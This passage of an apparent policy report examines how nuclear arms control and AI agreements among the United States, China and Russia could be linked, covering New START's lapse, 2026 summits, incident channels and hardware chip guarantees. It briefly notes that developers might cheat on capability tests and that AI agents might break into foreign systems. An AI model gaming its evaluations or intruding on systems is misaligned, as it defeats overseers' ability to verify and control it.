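The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar trade in the early 1970s. Moscow wanted to limit missile defences, where it feared American technology, and Washington wanted to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force. In May 1971 they agreed to negotiate on both together, and a year later they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The interim agreement let the Soviet Union keep more land-based missiles, while the United States had more bombers and was ahead in putting several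 warheads on one missile. The governments could reach a deal without matching forces. But both issues were nuclear, and both sides could use satellites to count the silos and the large radars that missile defences needed.

### Why linkage fails

Arvia could not easily check whether Corland had stopped its sabotage. If Arvia thought there was only a 40 per cent chance that Corland would keep its word, the promise would be worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, less than the 2 that Arvia would give up. Corland could more easily count Arvia's interceptors.

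Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, for which AI has no equivalent. For example, the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles prohibited the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors used neutron detectors to tell them apart. Methods for examining the inside of an AI model are not yet good enough for experts to agree on the results. AI also changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate. Private companies do most of the development, and they may not share their governments' priorities.

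Linkage also fails when the leader has little to gain. If Arvia made its data centres so resilient that it would lose only 1 from sabotage, it would refuse to give up 2 to prevent sabotage. Arvia could then wait while its position improved, but Corland would need a deal soon. Corland could also offer warhead cuts, but those would make it more vulnerable to the attack it feared.

Rewarding states for ending sabotage could also encourage it. A lagging state with nothing to trade could start hacking data centres so that it could offer to stop.

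The real rivalries offer fewer obvious trades than the example does. The United States is ahead of China in both warheads and compute, so China's best bargaining tools are minerals and manufacturing. China has little reason to accept a limit on warheads while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Russia matches the United States in nuclear arms and could offer limits on them in exchange for terms on AI or missile defence, but the United States would have to restrict itself in domains where it leads. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that after his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

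The Trump administration has also offered to reopen commerce with Russia if Moscow ends the fighting in Ukraine, but the war was still going on in November 2026. Russia evidently valued its war aims more than the commerce, or doubted that Washington would keep its promise.

### Nuclear talks after New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, or 800 including those not deployed, and provided for inspections and data exchanges. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), Washington justified letting it lapse by calling it obsolete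 because it left out China.

Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Seven months after New START expired, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration had still not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for nuclear arms talks, but the lack of any agreement by then supports his claim.

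Trump, Xi and Putin held their countries' first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their joint declaration, which has four points, on United Nations reform, refined petroleum, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. The leaders agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. They set no limits or dates, and did not mention AI.

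The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told the news agency Interfax that there was no basis for expecting formal talks soon, with Washington alone or with both countries. He also insisted that nuclear risks could not be separated from other influences on strategic stability, including new military technology. A country that lags in new technology has good reason to demand this linkage, but adding subjects is also an easy way to delay a negotiation.

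Smaller steps might not need linkage. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China notify one another before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with both of the others, so only an agreement between the United States and China is missing. China has given voluntary notice of two missile tests over the Pacific. It could also open a centre for urgent messages, like the round-the-clock centres in Washington and Moscow. On 11 September 2001, the American centre used its link to assure Moscow that the change in US defences was not aimed at Russia.

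More ambitiously, the think tank also suggests that all three observe New START's limit of 700 deployed launchers. China is unlikely to exceed that limit even if it loads every launcher it has, so the limit would not freeze China in third place, as a cap at its present number of warheads would. The proposal would reassure the United States less, because without formal verification Washington would have to rely on its own intelligence. Britain and France would probably be reluctant to join such talks, although their participation might help persuade China to take part.

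### Talks on AI without Russia

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia joined neither commitment, although the Soviet Union had built the partly automated Perimeter system.

The 2024 statement was easy to make because neither side had to give up a weapon or accept an inspector. It also left much unsettled, and Kimball points out that governments have no agreed definition of keeping a human "in the loop". A leader could make the final decision but have only minutes to question the AI-generated options they were choosing from. He recommends that nuclear-armed states report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations and discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop an AI system from escalating a conflict.

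American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected the next meeting by November. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

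The details of a US-China channel for AI incidents will be hard to settle. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country could be one trigger for using it. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious one must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the relationship can support much more than talks like these. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to think it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits.

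When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they went slightly further. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes his account beside a more general one from Xinhua, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the other, or which actions count as major. Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would set "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. By the end of November, the public results were statements by leaders rather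 than working procedures.

| Agreement or talks | Participants | Subject | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, 2011 to February 2026 | United States, Russia | Strategic warheads and launchers | China; AI; shorter-range nuclear weapons |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | Human control of nuclear use | Russia; AI in warning and advice |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | United States, China | AI risks and incident reports | Russia; nuclear limits |
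| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | United States, China, Russia | Future dialogue on nuclear risks | AI; any limits |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | United States, China | Human involvement in military AI | Russia; monitoring |

Russia takes part only in the nuclear talks, where it is a pole. That seems natural if the purpose is to manage each domain separately, but it means nobody negotiates with Russia about how AI might affect its nuclear forces.

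### What separate agreements would leave out

An agreement between Washington and Beijing on AI could protect their nuclear forces from each other without protecting Russia's. If the two promised not to use AI to track each other's missile launchers, American analysts could still use it to track Russian ones. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not help if an AI agent broke into a Russian warning system. Russia and the United States could build on their 2013 agreement to report cyber incidents through their nuclear risk reduction centres. The Obama administration used that link in 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election.

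The agreement could also leave Russia further behind. Bessent has said the dialogue could address the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. One way to limit that spread would be to stop releasing the strongest open-weight models, but Russia and other lagging states would lose access to them too. China advocates a central role for the United Nations in governing AI, which would at least give these states a voice.

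India and Pakistan would need arrangements of their own. During their conflict in May 2025, India struck an air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. A similar strike that relied on AI to choose targets could cause a nuclear crisis without breaking any promise Trump and Xi had made.

A nuclear agreement with no terms on AI would have the opposite gap. Suppose Arvia and Corland each keep 1,550 warheads, and better AI raises the share of Corland's warheads that Arvia could destroy from 90 to 99 per cent. The number that would survive falls from 155 to about 15, even though both sides have obeyed the treaty. With arsenals of 500 each, only five would survive. A state that lags in AI therefore has reason to resist deep cuts unless it also gets limits on the AI that could threaten its remaining warheads.

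CNAS recommends including AI in nuclear diplomacy and nuclear risks in AI diplomacy. The three governments could do this without a single comprehensive treaty. They could agree on launch notifications now and discuss AI-assisted tracking of nuclear forces in the same meetings, so that disagreement about AI would not delay the simpler measure.

### Building guarantees into chips

A leader could also try to prove that its AI poses no threat to a lagging state's nuclear forces. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how AI chips could supply the proof. Each chip would have an extra processor that monitors its use, inside a casing designed to disable the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could certify some facts about the chip's work, such as how much computing a training run used, without revealing the model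 or its data. It could also enforce rules by blocking work that breaks them.

A rival would have to trust the processor, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs each supply one and that the chip lock itself if the two processors' outputs differ. States outside the blocs could trust the result if they trusted the blocs not to collude. Russia would find that difficult if the United States and China led the two blocs.

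Inspectors would also test a sample of new chips. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised chip if there were 1,000 of them, and a 95 per cent chance if there were 3,000. Sampling could therefore expose a large secret project, but it would do much less to stop theft, since a thief might need only one compromised chip to extract a powerful model.

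Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that the state leading in AI could make. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep the leader from getting too far ahead, for example by limiting its training compute or sharing its best models. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader keep advancing as long as it did not threaten other states' independence, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. They expect leaders to prefer the sovereignty guarantee, because they would give up less under it, and lagging states to prefer limits on the lead.

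One form of balance-of-power guarantee would let each bloc switch off much of the other's compute by withholding a licence that the chips needed to keep running. This is a gentler version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It would be very lopsided between the United States and Russia, because Russia has so little compute to switch off. The United States would want something else in return, probably limits on nuclear weapons, so the deal would again depend on issue linkage.

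### What the chips could verify

Hardware is much better at measuring how much computing a state does than at revealing what the results are for.

| Promise | How well chips could verify it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs stay below a compute limit | Fairly well | Unregistered chips; better algorithms |
| Models stay below a level of ability | Poorly at present | Developers may be able to cheat on the tests |
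| A drone requires human approval | Possibly | Its owner could replace the chip in a war |
| AI does not track another state's missile launchers | Very poorly | The software may need few chips and resembles civilian image analysis |
| Research produces no new threat to nuclear forces | Very poorly | Inspectors would have to monitor nearly all research |

The compute limit is the easiest promise to check, but it would not stop a leader from improving its algorithms. Aarne and Petrie also note that it may be difficult for a chip to detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone carries parcels or bombs. The same problem applies to satellite images, because software that finds missile trucks differs little from software that counts lorries. An army could also run the missile-finding software on a modest number of chips outside the system.

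Older forms of arms control would work better for threats that depend on large equipment. Satellites can observe interceptor sites and radars whatever software runs on them, and a treaty could limit their number, as the ABM Treaty did. But the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Chips that enforced a rule could make a promise harder to break, because they would keep blocking prohibited work after a government changed its mind. A state that can make its own chips could build new ones without the restriction, but the delay would give rivals time to respond.

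Lagging states also have to decide when to bargain. If Corland accepts a promise from Arvia that covers only the threats Corland can foresee, Arvia can keep advancing until it discovers one that nobody foresaw. By then Corland would have less to offer and less power to object, so Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to push for broader limits while they still have military and economic leverage.
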